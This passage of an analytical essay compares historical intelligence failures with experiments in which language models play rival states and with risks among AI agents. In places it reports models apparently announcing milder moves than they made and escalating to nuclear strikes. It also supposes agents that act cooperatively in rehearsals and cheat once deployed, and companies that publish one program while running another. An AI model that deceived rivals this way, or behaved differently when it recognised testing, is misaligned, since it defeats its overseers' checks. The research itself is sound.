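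Correcting what an adversary believes is also difficult. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, studied whether international bodies can do this. He traced events in the Concert of Europe, the meetings at which the great powers managed crises after the Napoleonic Wars, and in four United Nations peacekeeping missions. He rated the evidence that transparency reduced unwarranted fears as moderate to strong in Cambodia and Namibia, moderate to weak in Cyprus and on the Golan Heights, and weak for the Concert.

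The Cambodian mission had to organise an election in 1993 after more than twenty years of civil war. Some voters suspected that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would transmit their votes to satellites. Lindley credits the mission's radio station and other educational efforts with calming such rumours, and turnout reached 90%. The presence of 16,000 peacekeepers also helped. But the Khmer Rouge, the armed movement that had once ruled Cambodia, did not believe the mission's reports that Vietnamese forces had left.

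Lindley found a similar problem in Cyprus, where Greek and Turkish Cypriots were often too suspicious to accept what peacekeepers told them about building work near the buffer zone. He concludes that transparency works best in a "Goldilocks zone", where people have some mistaken fears but new information can still change their minds. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew a lot about each other, so inspectors could add little. These ratings are his own judgements, and reassuring voters is very different from reassuring a government that fears a nuclear attack. The American officials who dismissed Britain's warning in 1984 behaved more like the suspicious Cypriots.

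Even accurate knowledge of the other side's position can make a bargain harder to reach. After the 1973 war, Henry Kissinger carried messages between Israel and Syria, deliberately filtering and slowing what each heard from the other. Lindley thinks this almost certainly helped prevent deadlock or something worse. Hiding a concession from outsiders can also help. In 1962 Kennedy could promise to remove the missiles from Turkey partly because he kept the promise secret from the NATO allies and the American public.

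### Time and a channel

The fourth explanation is that knowledge helps when leaders have time to think and a way to talk to the other side. Kennedy had six days to consider his response before he announced the discovery of the missiles, and his brother could meet the Soviet ambassador. Israel had a few hours between Marwan's warning and the attack, too little time to make its message to Egypt convincing.

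Before the Concert of Europe, the great powers had managed crises only in separate pairs. Five states need ten two-way meetings for each to talk to every other, whereas a single conference lets them all talk together. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, compares five of the Concert's crises with an earlier one, the first partition of Poland in 1772. He finds that meeting together modestly increased transparency in four of the five.

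In the most striking of the five crises, Russia occupied Poland and supported Prussia's claim to Saxony. On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty of alliance against Russia and Prussia. The British foreign secretary told the tsar about it the next day, and Russia then made Prussia back down. The information helped end the crisis without war by making a threat clear rather than by calming anyone's fears. Lindley found that the same exchange of information could raise tension and then help to lower it. All five crises ended without a war between the great powers, so we can't tell from them how often such threats fail.

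RYAN is the clearest evidence that time and a channel are not enough to calm a conflict. It lasted ten years, although Soviet and American diplomats could talk throughout. A crisis can also end peacefully without a channel, as Able Archer did when the exercise finished. Time and a channel seem to help most when both governments want to avoid war and each believes at least some of what the other says. Both conditions held by the final weekend of the Cuban crisis, but only the first held for Soviet and American leaders in 1983.

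### Why six famous cases can mislead

Historians write about crises because they were dangerous, and they write much less about disputes that good intelligence quietly settled. Suppose accurate intelligence calms 90 disputes and worsens 10. If historians study all 10 that worsened but only 9 that calmed, intelligence will have worsened the dispute in more than half of the cases they study, although the true share is 10%.

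Small misreadings are also easy to miss. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts* describes how, in 1931, a Greek soldier crossed the border to tell Bulgarian soldiers that some mules were wandering across it. The Bulgarians misunderstood his intentions and shot him dead, which led to a firefight. Few histories of war and intelligence would include this, but such incidents may be better evidence of how often soldiers misjudge each other than the Cuban crisis is.

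The six cases are not independent either. The missile gap probably helped cause the Cuban crisis, RYAN influenced how Moscow watched Able Archer, and the same two superpowers appear in nearly every case. With so few cases and four explanations, almost any explanation will fit several cases by chance.

We also can't infer much about how close a nuclear war came from the fact that none happened. If five crises each carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in all five would be about 95%. If each carried a 10% risk, the chance would still be about 59%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should therefore become only moderately more confident in the lower one after five crises without nuclear war, going from 50% to about 62%.

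To judge whether knowledge reduced the danger, historians also have to imagine what leaders would have done without it. For example, they have to ask how Kennedy would have reacted if Khrushchev had revealed the finished missiles himself. The surviving documents can make some answers look more likely than others, but they cannot settle the question because the leaders never faced those decisions.

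## Experiments with AI agents that model each other in simulated conflicts

Researchers can simulate crises in which large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the rival states. They can make a model write down its prediction before it moves, compare the prediction with what the rival did, and, unlike historians, rerun the crisis under different rules. The players are software and lose nothing in a simulated war, but the games give a direct view of how each side models the other, which archives seldom offer.

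### Predictions written before each move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The two imaginary states loosely resemble the superpowers of about 1958 to 1962. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, 16 army divisions and a young president who worries about looking weak. State Beta has 347 warheads, 140 divisions and a premier known for dramatic gestures.

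Each turn has three steps. In the first, the model reflects on the situation and writes down whether the rival's announcements have matched its actions and how good its own forecasts are. It also judges how well the rival can predict its moves, which requires a second-order model. In the second, it forecasts the rival's next move and gives its reasons. In the third, it announces what it intends to do and then chooses a move, which may differ from the announcement. The software passes the text from each step to the next, so the model's input includes its own forecast when it chooses.

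The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population. They saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne also gave each one a hidden number between −95 and 1,000. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, along with the other's actual move. An announcement therefore could not deter the rival's move that turn, and could affect only the rival's later moves and the announcer's reputation.

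The software also caused accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level option, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only that model was told the change was unintended.

Payne's scoring rules strongly influenced the results. The side that chose the more aggressive option usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A player that correctly predicted its opponent's restraint therefore had a good reason to attack, because it could gain territory easily. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. When it played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne calls this a stalemate, but it would be a very good result in a real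 crisis.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Payne compared each forecast with the rival's actual move. In the table, a positive bias means that a model underestimated its rivals' aggression.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | +43 |
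| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | −55 |

These figures are for the whole tournament, though Payne's main text attributes the same average errors to the games without deadlines.

The errors are hard to interpret because the options are unevenly spaced. Everything from a formal protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100 points, while two neighbouring nuclear options can be more than 100 points apart. An error of 85 points could be the difference between diplomacy and a full invasion, or less than one step between nuclear options. Payne counts a forecast within 50 points as exact, so a model that predicted its rival would recall an ambassador (10 points) would be counted as exact even if the rival started artillery exchanges and air strikes (60 points).

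The models also misjudged why their rivals acted as they did. Claude's moves below 200 points matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude could not predict or control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude was deceiving GPT-5.2 on purpose, and that GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced, was projecting its own reasoning onto Claude, which would be mirror-imaging.

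Payne may be right, but GPT-5.2's interpretation is not clearly wrong. A rival saw each announcement only after the move, so Claude gained no immediate surprise by understating its plans. Claude may sometimes have written an announcement and then chosen a stronger move.

### What happened on the last turn

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in all eight, compared with one in six of its games without a deadline.

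GPT-5.2's rivals were slow to expect this. In one game, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and the winner after 15 turns would take everything. Claude noted that for five turns GPT-5.2 had chosen major conventional operations, exactly as it had announced, and predicted that it would do the same on the last turn. But GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover", then made a limited nuclear strike and won.

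Claude had good evidence for its forecast. After five identical moves, Laplace's rule of succession, which gave a rough value for the refugee reports from Cuba, would put the chance of a different move at 1 in 7, or about 14%. But this assumes that the next turn is like the earlier ones. Earlier in the game, GPT-5.2 could show restraint and still have a chance to recover, but on the last turn restraint meant certain defeat. Much like the Israeli conception of 1973, Claude's reading was well founded until the conditions behind it changed.

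Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude interpreted as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's major cities and won the game.

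Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. It expected an all-out conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2's announcement that turn matched the move it chose, though Gemini couldn't see the announcement in time. GPT-5.2 may have changed course late rather than planned a deception.

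The deadlines may not have caused these changes, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, Payne told each side that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, he wrote in the instructions that "all options must be considered" to avoid the destruction of the regime. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But GPT-5.2 also won all four of its games in the two less extreme scenarios, the minerals race and the standoff, which makes the deadline a plausible explanation.

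### When both sides know the end

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of a known ending more cleanly, in 320 much simpler games. In each round, two copies of the same model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but in the baseline version Chupilkin told the players only that the number of rounds was unknown.

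He then changed one thing at a time, letting the players send public messages, adding a third player or telling the players there would be exactly ten rounds. Each model played 20 games of each version. The table gives the share of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Baseline | With messages | Three players | Known end |
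|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| **All games** | **65%** | **42.5%** | **81.3%** | **100%** |

When the players knew the game would end after round ten, every game ended in war. In round ten, a player has no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does. If both players expect an attack in round ten, they have no reason to hold back in round nine, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and some of the models used the term in their private reasoning. War began in the first round in 60 of the 80 games, and in the tenth round in only one.

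Both players attacked at once in 65% of these wars. If each expected the other to attack, both were right, and both ended up worse off than if they had kept the peace. Accurate mutual modelling can therefore lead to war when neither side can commit to waiting. But the models were probably trained on many textbook accounts of this argument, so the result may reflect their skill at applying a famous proof more than how they would behave in an unfamiliar conflict.

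Other models have behaved differently when an interaction was likely to end soon. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The language models played against each other and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move.

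When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 88%. When the chance was 75%, Gemini's rate fell to 2%, but GPT-4o mini's rose to 96%. A player who assumed that all language models cooperate less when a game is likely to end soon would have misjudged GPT-4o mini.

### Messages that arrived too late

In Chupilkin's games, public messages cut the share of wars from 65% to 42.5%. He attributes the drop partly to what the models wrote. Some promised restraint or praised their partnership, and one copy of GPT-5 proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it a round earlier, a little like the advance notice of military exercises agreed in Helsinki.

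But a player could read the other's first message only in round two, and almost all the wars had started by then. Without messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round. With messages, 33 of 34 did, so the first round accounts for the whole difference of 18 wars. After that round, 29 games without messages and 47 with them were still peaceful, and only one in each group later ended in war. The content of the messages cannot explain the fall, because the two groups diverged before anyone read a message.

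Knowing that messages were possible might still have mattered, because a player that expects to coordinate later has more reason to survive the first round. Or the mention of communication in the instructions may have made the models write and act more cooperatively. To separate these explanations, Chupilkin could promise the players a message channel and then replace the messages with random text. If first-round attacks stayed equally rare, that would confirm that the promise was enough. Mentioning communication in the instructions without offering any would test whether the wording alone had this effect.

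The result for three players also needs care. With more players there are more chances for somebody to attack, even if none of them becomes more fearful. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75% of baseline games. If each copy decides independently, this means that each attacks half the time:

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

With three copies, the chance that at least one attacks would be

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The same calculation for each of the four models gives an average of about 71%, compared with the 81.3% that Chupilkin observed. Simple counting may therefore explain around a third of the increase. Much of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline games but did so in six of its 20 three-player games.

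Chupilkin's main findings hold when he leaves out any one of the models. He argues, reasonably, that no experiment could be expected to give the same figures under every wording of the instructions. But wording is a bigger concern here than in most games, because most of the wars began in the first round, when a player knows only what the instructions tell it about its rival. Rivals also had no hidden strength or intentions for players to discover, so the games test fear and commitment much better than they test intelligence about rivals.

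### Threats and trust

Rivals in Payne's games usually did not back down. They de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The rate was lower after actual nuclear use, though Payne gives it as 18% in his text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in a table. Rivals de-escalated about as often after explicit conditional threats (77 of 285, or 27%) as after nuclear-level moves overall.

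These figures suggest that threats were weak, but they need to be compared with how often rivals de-escalated after conventional moves. If rivals also did so a quarter of the time, the nuclear moves made no difference. If they did so only a tenth of the time, nuclear moves more than doubled the rate.

No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move they made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but his rules may explain it as much as the models do, because a player that made a concession lost ground and could not receive anything in return. Kennedy could offer to remove the missiles from Turkey because both he and Khrushchev gained from a settlement. Payne's rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues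 (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne also claims that conflict came sooner when both sides found each other credible. The claim is based on the three games in which models played copies of themselves.

| Players | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear-level move | Length of game |
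|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The table does not support the claim. The pair with low credibility was the first to make a nuclear-level move, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played for as long as the rules allowed without using a nuclear weapon. The three games also involved different models and apparently different scenarios, which could also have affected the results. The Claude game shows that two credible players can escalate quickly, but not that their credibility caused the escalation.

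A narrower version of the claim has better support. A player can become known for holding back, and its rivals may then attack because they expect it to hold back again. Rivals often rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible, and Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its threats. GPT-5.2's four losses in games without deadlines fit this account well, though any restrained player would have lost ground under Payne's scoring.

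### Does thinking about an opponent reduce cooperation?

In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, the models wrote a short explanation for each of nearly 32,000 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros took a random tenth of these and had two other language models judge whether each explanation discussed the opponent's likely strategy. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated in 83% of the moves where it discussed its opponent and 94% of those where it did not. OpenAI's model cooperated in 86% and 100%, respectively.

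Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that reasoning about an opponent draws a model's attention to the risk of being exploited. If so, modeling a rival more accurately could make AI agents less cooperative. But the groups of explanations without such reasoning were small, with 17 from Gemini and 27 from OpenAI. The two models that judged the explanations also applied different standards. One required a definite theory about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves.

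A more serious problem is that a player making its first move has no past behaviour to discuss, and in long games the models usually seem to have opened by cooperating. Suppose a model cooperates in all 100 of its opening moves without discussing its opponent, and discusses the opponent in all 900 of its later moves, cooperating in 85% of them. Discussing the opponent will be correlated with less cooperation, even though it had no effect on the model's moves.

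The figures fit this explanation quite well. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, matches average about 10 rounds, so about 10% of moves are opening moves. By the same reasoning, opening moves should make up about 25% of moves when the chance is 25%, and about 75% when it is 75%. Gemini's explanations left out the opponent 8%, 19% and 70% of the time in these three conditions. Opening moves are probably not the whole explanation, since Payne and Alloui-Cros also found later moves without any discussion of the opponent.

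Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by including only moves made just after an opponent defected. OpenAI's model retaliated 76% of the time when it discussed the opponent and never when it did not. This still doesn't show that discussing the opponent caused the retaliation. A model already inclined to retaliate may write about the opponent's bad behaviour to justify it, while one inclined to forgive may write about trust. To test for cause, researchers would have to give copies of a model identical positions and randomly tell some to analyse the opponent and others not to.

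One mistake by Gemini suggests that a model's written reasoning can affect its choice. In the tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini calculated the average match length as four rounds, when it is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3. It then gave the four-round length as a reason to cooperate and cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. This is a single example, but researchers could test the effect by inserting the wrong number into many samples of a model's reasoning and checking whether its moves change.

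In the last tournament, three language models from different companies played against each other and against a random player and a program that updated its beliefs about its opponents. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that even the usually ruthless Gemini worked out that it was not facing simple programs. But the players saw only the rules and the history of moves, not who their opponents were. After both sides had cooperated, Gemini cooperated again 99% of the time, so it would have cooperated a lot with any friendly partner.

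### Changing the forecast directly

These three studies either compare models that differ in many ways besides how accurately they understand their rivals, or change the rules of the game for every player. None of them deliberately varies that accuracy and measures the effect on the conflict. Claude forecast better than Gemini and also won more games, but this does not show that better forecasts made it win, or that they made the games more or less violent.

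Payne's design would make a direct test fairly easy, because the model receives the forecast as a separate piece of text before it decides. A researcher could stop a game at one turn and replay that turn many times with the forecast replaced. In some replays the model would receive the rival's actual next move, and in others a forecast that was much too aggressive or too mild. Everything else would stay the same, so differences in the model's chosen moves would come from the forecast.

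An even simpler test would use the program that updated its beliefs. It assigns a probability to each of four strategies its opponent might be using, revises the probabilities after every move, and picks the best reply to the most likely one. In the tournament with the newer language models and a 10% chance of ending each round, its copies increased from 2 to 7 of the 24 players. Researchers could give it false starting beliefs, such as that nearly everyone always defects, and measure how many partnerships it ruins before the evidence corrects those beliefs.

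Such tests would also need better rules than Payne's. If a nuclear exchange did both sides far more harm than the territory was worth, a player could use an accurate forecast to decide when to stop as well as when to push. The tests would need many more games, too. Payne acknowledges that 21 are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that newer versions of the models might behave differently.

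## How far the comparison between states and AI agents holds

The language models in those experiments commanded imaginary armies. Real AI agents are more likely to buy supplies, settle claims or guard computer networks on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that even agents that serve their principals faithfully can come into conflict, because the principals want different things. They define conflict as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so the term covers lawsuits and failed sales as well as wars. The causes they list include private information and the inability to commit, which Fearon also used to explain war.

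### A supplier that stops bluffing

Israeli analysts in 1973 had a well-founded model of Egypt and explained away the evidence against it. An AI procurement agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a manufacturer's agent has bought parts from a supplier's agent for a year. The supplier has often threatened to sell elsewhere but has always given way, so the buyer's agent records in its profile of the supplier a 2% chance that a rival customer exists. Then the supplier finds one, and it stops offering discounts, lengthens its delivery times and lets a quote expire. Each sign is three times as likely if there is a rival customer as if there isn't, and the signs are otherwise independent.

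An agent that weighs the three signs together should raise the chance to about 36%:

0.02 × 27 / (0.02 × 27 + 0.98) ≈ 0.36

But if the agent reloads its stored profile before each conversation, it starts from the original 2% every time and weighs only one new sign, so its estimate never rises above 6%. It then makes its usual low offer and loses the parts.

Research has found that language models sometimes update their beliefs too little and sometimes too much. *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 sometimes failed to update its beliefs on simple patterns of fact. It also describes models that gave up correct answers when a user contradicted them, which a supplier could exploit just by insisting. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these findings are weak evidence of how often newer models make such errors. Narrow training may be a more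 lasting cause. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent trained against too few kinds of negotiator can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

### Five alarms from one observation

In the RYAN programme, an analyst in Moscow could mistake one newspaper story for several independent reports. The same mistake could occur among AI agents if five companies' network-defence agents share warnings. One detects odd traffic from a competitor's servers and posts a report, and the other four rewrite it and post their own versions. A sixth agent that counts these as five independent sources will greatly overestimate the chance that an attack is under way, and may cut off the competitor.

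Rewriting can also damage the facts. Hammond and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, and tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They told the model to change the style, for example to a humorous tone, so a plain security report would probably keep more of its facts. But even a faithful rewrite removes the wording that might reveal a common source.

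Software agents can easily avoid counting the same observation twice if each report carries a label identifying the original observation. This fails if agents drop the labels. Labels also don't stop agents from padding their reports, and agents whose owners reward them for the number of threats they report have much the same reason to do so as the KGB officers in London had.

### A drill that looks like an attack

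During Able Archer, NATO did not realise how threatening its exercise looked. An AI agent could make the same mistake. If two electricity companies in neighbouring countries each had a network-defence agent, one agent might start a yearly drill in which it isolates its control servers, changes passwords and scans outside addresses, including the neighbour's, for exploitable weaknesses. The neighbour's agent would detect a company tightening its own defences while probing others, and would block the traffic and scan back. The first agent would have no record of doing anything hostile, so it would treat the response as an unprovoked attack.

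This can happen without anything like human fear, as long as each agent has the goal of protecting its own network and does not estimate how its actions look from outside. Developers could easily overlook the problem, because an agent drilling alone does nothing wrong, and Hammond and colleagues say that developers test today's systems in isolation.

In a simpler experiment, they trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, so a brief message could have solved the problem. The electricity companies could likewise announce their drills, but their agents would have more reason to doubt each other's messages,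 since an attacker can also announce a drill.

### Inspectors that can forget

Inspection by mutual agreement might work better among AI agents than among states. Suppose two hospital groups' purchasing agents compete for a scarce drug, and each stockpiles it in case the other does. They agree to hold no more than 30 days' supply and to let each other check their records. But the records also show suppliers and prices, which would help each agent outbid the other. The negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty limited how sharp the cameras could be for a similar reason.

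Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could commit to erasing private information it has received, whereas people cannot forget at will and may leak what they learn. One hospital group could therefore admit a copy of the other's agent, let it read all the records, allow it to report only "over 30 days" or "under 30 days", and then delete it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would make cheating easier to catch without making an attack more profitable. It would still be difficult for the inspected group to check that the copy was gone, and for the inspecting group to check that the records were genuine.

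### Copies, speed and selective disclosure

Rival states rarely had the same analyst working for both of them, but many competing agents may run on the same few underlying models. Three defence agents that each catch 90% of attacks and raise false alarms in 5% of quiet weeks are as good as the indicators described at the start. With attacks in preparation in 1 week out of 1,000, three independent alarms meant an 85% chance of a real one. If half of the agents' false alarms come from a flaw they share, all three will be wrong together in about 2.5% of quiet weeks, and the chance falls to about 3%:

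0.001 × 0.73 / (0.001 × 0.73 + 0.025 × 0.999) ≈ 0.03

Similar training may also help agents predict each other. Mirror-imaging misleads governments because their rivals reason differently, but two copies of one model may reason alike. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate, because its opponent will probably make the same choice. But all of Chupilkin's games between copies ended in war when the players knew which round was the last, so copies do not reliably reason this way. Copies with different instructions and secrets may also choose differently.

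Owners can run an agent through thousands of rehearsals before giving it any authority, and replay a failed negotiation to find out what went wrong. A competitor that buys the same product can make offers to its own copy until it finds the lowest one the agent accepts. Kennedy could not test offers on a copy of Khrushchev in this way. Rehearsals are less informative if the agent can recognise them, because it could then cooperate in the rehearsal and cheat in the real negotiation.

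AI agents can act faster than states, which is mostly a danger. Perroots had time to consider the Soviet alert and recommend that American forces not raise theirs. If two defence agents each respond to the other within a second, they can take ten hostile steps in ten seconds, before anyone has read the first warning. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

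Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when the behaviour of interacting systems crosses a threshold, as when trading stopped briefly during the 2010 crash. But a company that pauses alone may lose to one that does not, so the rule has to apply to both. A pause also helps only if somebody uses it well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operators of an automated American missile-defence system had one minute to override it, but they trusted it, and it shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard.

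Finally, owners can disclose far more about an agent than a government could about its leaders, including its instructions, records and code, and they can choose which parts to disclose. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player picks whichever of two moves has the better worst case. Without further information, it moves right and its opponent gets 2. If the opponent truthfully reveals how it would respond to a move left, this rules out the outcome the cautious player feared, so the cautious player moves left and the opponent gets 3. The cautious player's worst case also improves, but the opponent chooses what to reveal and has no reason to reveal anything that would lower its own payoff.

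### Agents that read each other's code

AI agents that fully disclose their code to each other can make a kind of agreement that states never could. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can compare with its own. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so both players get 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets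 at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Identical code is a very strict condition. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build less fragile programs, which search for a proof about what the other program will do. They can cooperate without having the same code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

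*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler design. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after 20 levels on average. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. With three players, each program has to simulate two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that each simulation then starts nearly two new ones on average, so their number keeps growing, and proposes a more general design.

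The main practical obstacle is showing that the published code is the code that controls the agent, since a company could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Even the real code may reveal little when the agent is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a vast set of learned numbers rather than a readable rule. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible. According to Hammond and colleagues, this kind of mutual transparency had no practical application as of 2025.

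If the obstacle disappeared, agents could also make more convincing threats. Suppose an agent shows that its code will reject any split that gives it less than 90 out of 100. A flexible opponent does best to accept the remaining 10. If both agents display such code, they never reach a deal. The Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a commitment can deter an attack, but it can be disastrous if a false alarm sets it off.

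### Disclosing a secret on conditions

Program equilibrium in its original form assumes that players have no secrets about their strength or aims. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players who have such secrets. In its example, one country offers another a share of some territory without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measured its strength would also discover where that point is.

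Suppose the first country would gain 10 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 15 from one on the wrong place. If it has even odds of guessing right, an attack is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 on average, so it does not attack. If an inspection shows it the right place, it can attack and gain 10 for certain. A strong country may therefore refuse inspectors even though proof of its strength could prevent a war, much as Coe and Vaynman argue Iraq did.

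In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each country submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the other's program is committed to doing its part of the agreement, which here would include a fair split and no sneak attack. Otherwise, the program carries out a punishment. They prove that rational players can reach any efficient outcome this way, provided that each gets at least what it could secure while being punished. But the proof does not establish which outcome they will choose, and two agents with different ideas of a fair split may still fail to agree.

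For programs that simulate each other, cooperation again requires a small chance of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit. If that chance is 1%, the formula in the proof limits the cheat's expected gain to about 2% of the largest possible payoff:

1 / 0.99² − 1 ≈ 0.02

The main obstacle is that the code may contain the secret, so a country that hands over its program to let the other check its commitments may reveal its weak point before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the first. Or copies of both agents could read each other's full code inside a sealed computer system and report only what the programs agree to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the system would delete its contents. The agents would then need to trust the sealed system,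 which might be easier than trusting each other but is still a serious engineering problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither the human institutions nor the AI systems of their time could meet these requirements.

### Fewer fights or better exploitation

In the opening bargaining example, a defender that could tell strong challengers from weak ones never had to fight. An agent that estimates its opponent's alternatives accurately should likewise make fewer offers that the opponent has to refuse. Among the historical cases, Cuba supports this best, because the photographs let Kennedy choose a limited response and bargain while Khrushchev could still retreat. Able Archer supports the related claim that agents should model what others believe about them, because most of NATO did not know that the Soviets were afraid.

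The same example also shows how accurate modelling can become exploitation, because the defender kept everything saved by avoiding war. Suppose the uninformed defender had been more cautious and always offered 60 instead of 30. There would have been no war to prevent, and learning that a challenger was weak would only have let the defender take 30 from it by cutting the offer from 60 to 30.

The Yom Kippur War is the clearest historical support for the view that knowing an adversary well can help an attacker. Egypt knew that Israel would probably mistake its preparations for an exercise, and used this to surprise it. The best examples of first strikes that relied on good intelligence about the enemy's forces are Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's on Egypt in 1967. A defence agent that learns exactly when a competitor's network is unprotected could have a similar reason to strike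 before the protection is restored.

Greater general ability may not be enough to prevent conflict between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues argue that bargaining fails because each side has an incentive to demand more and risk refusal, and a cleverer agent has the same incentive. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) reached agreement with people less often than one that imitated human negotiators. That agent was primitive by current standards, but its behaviour fits the theory.

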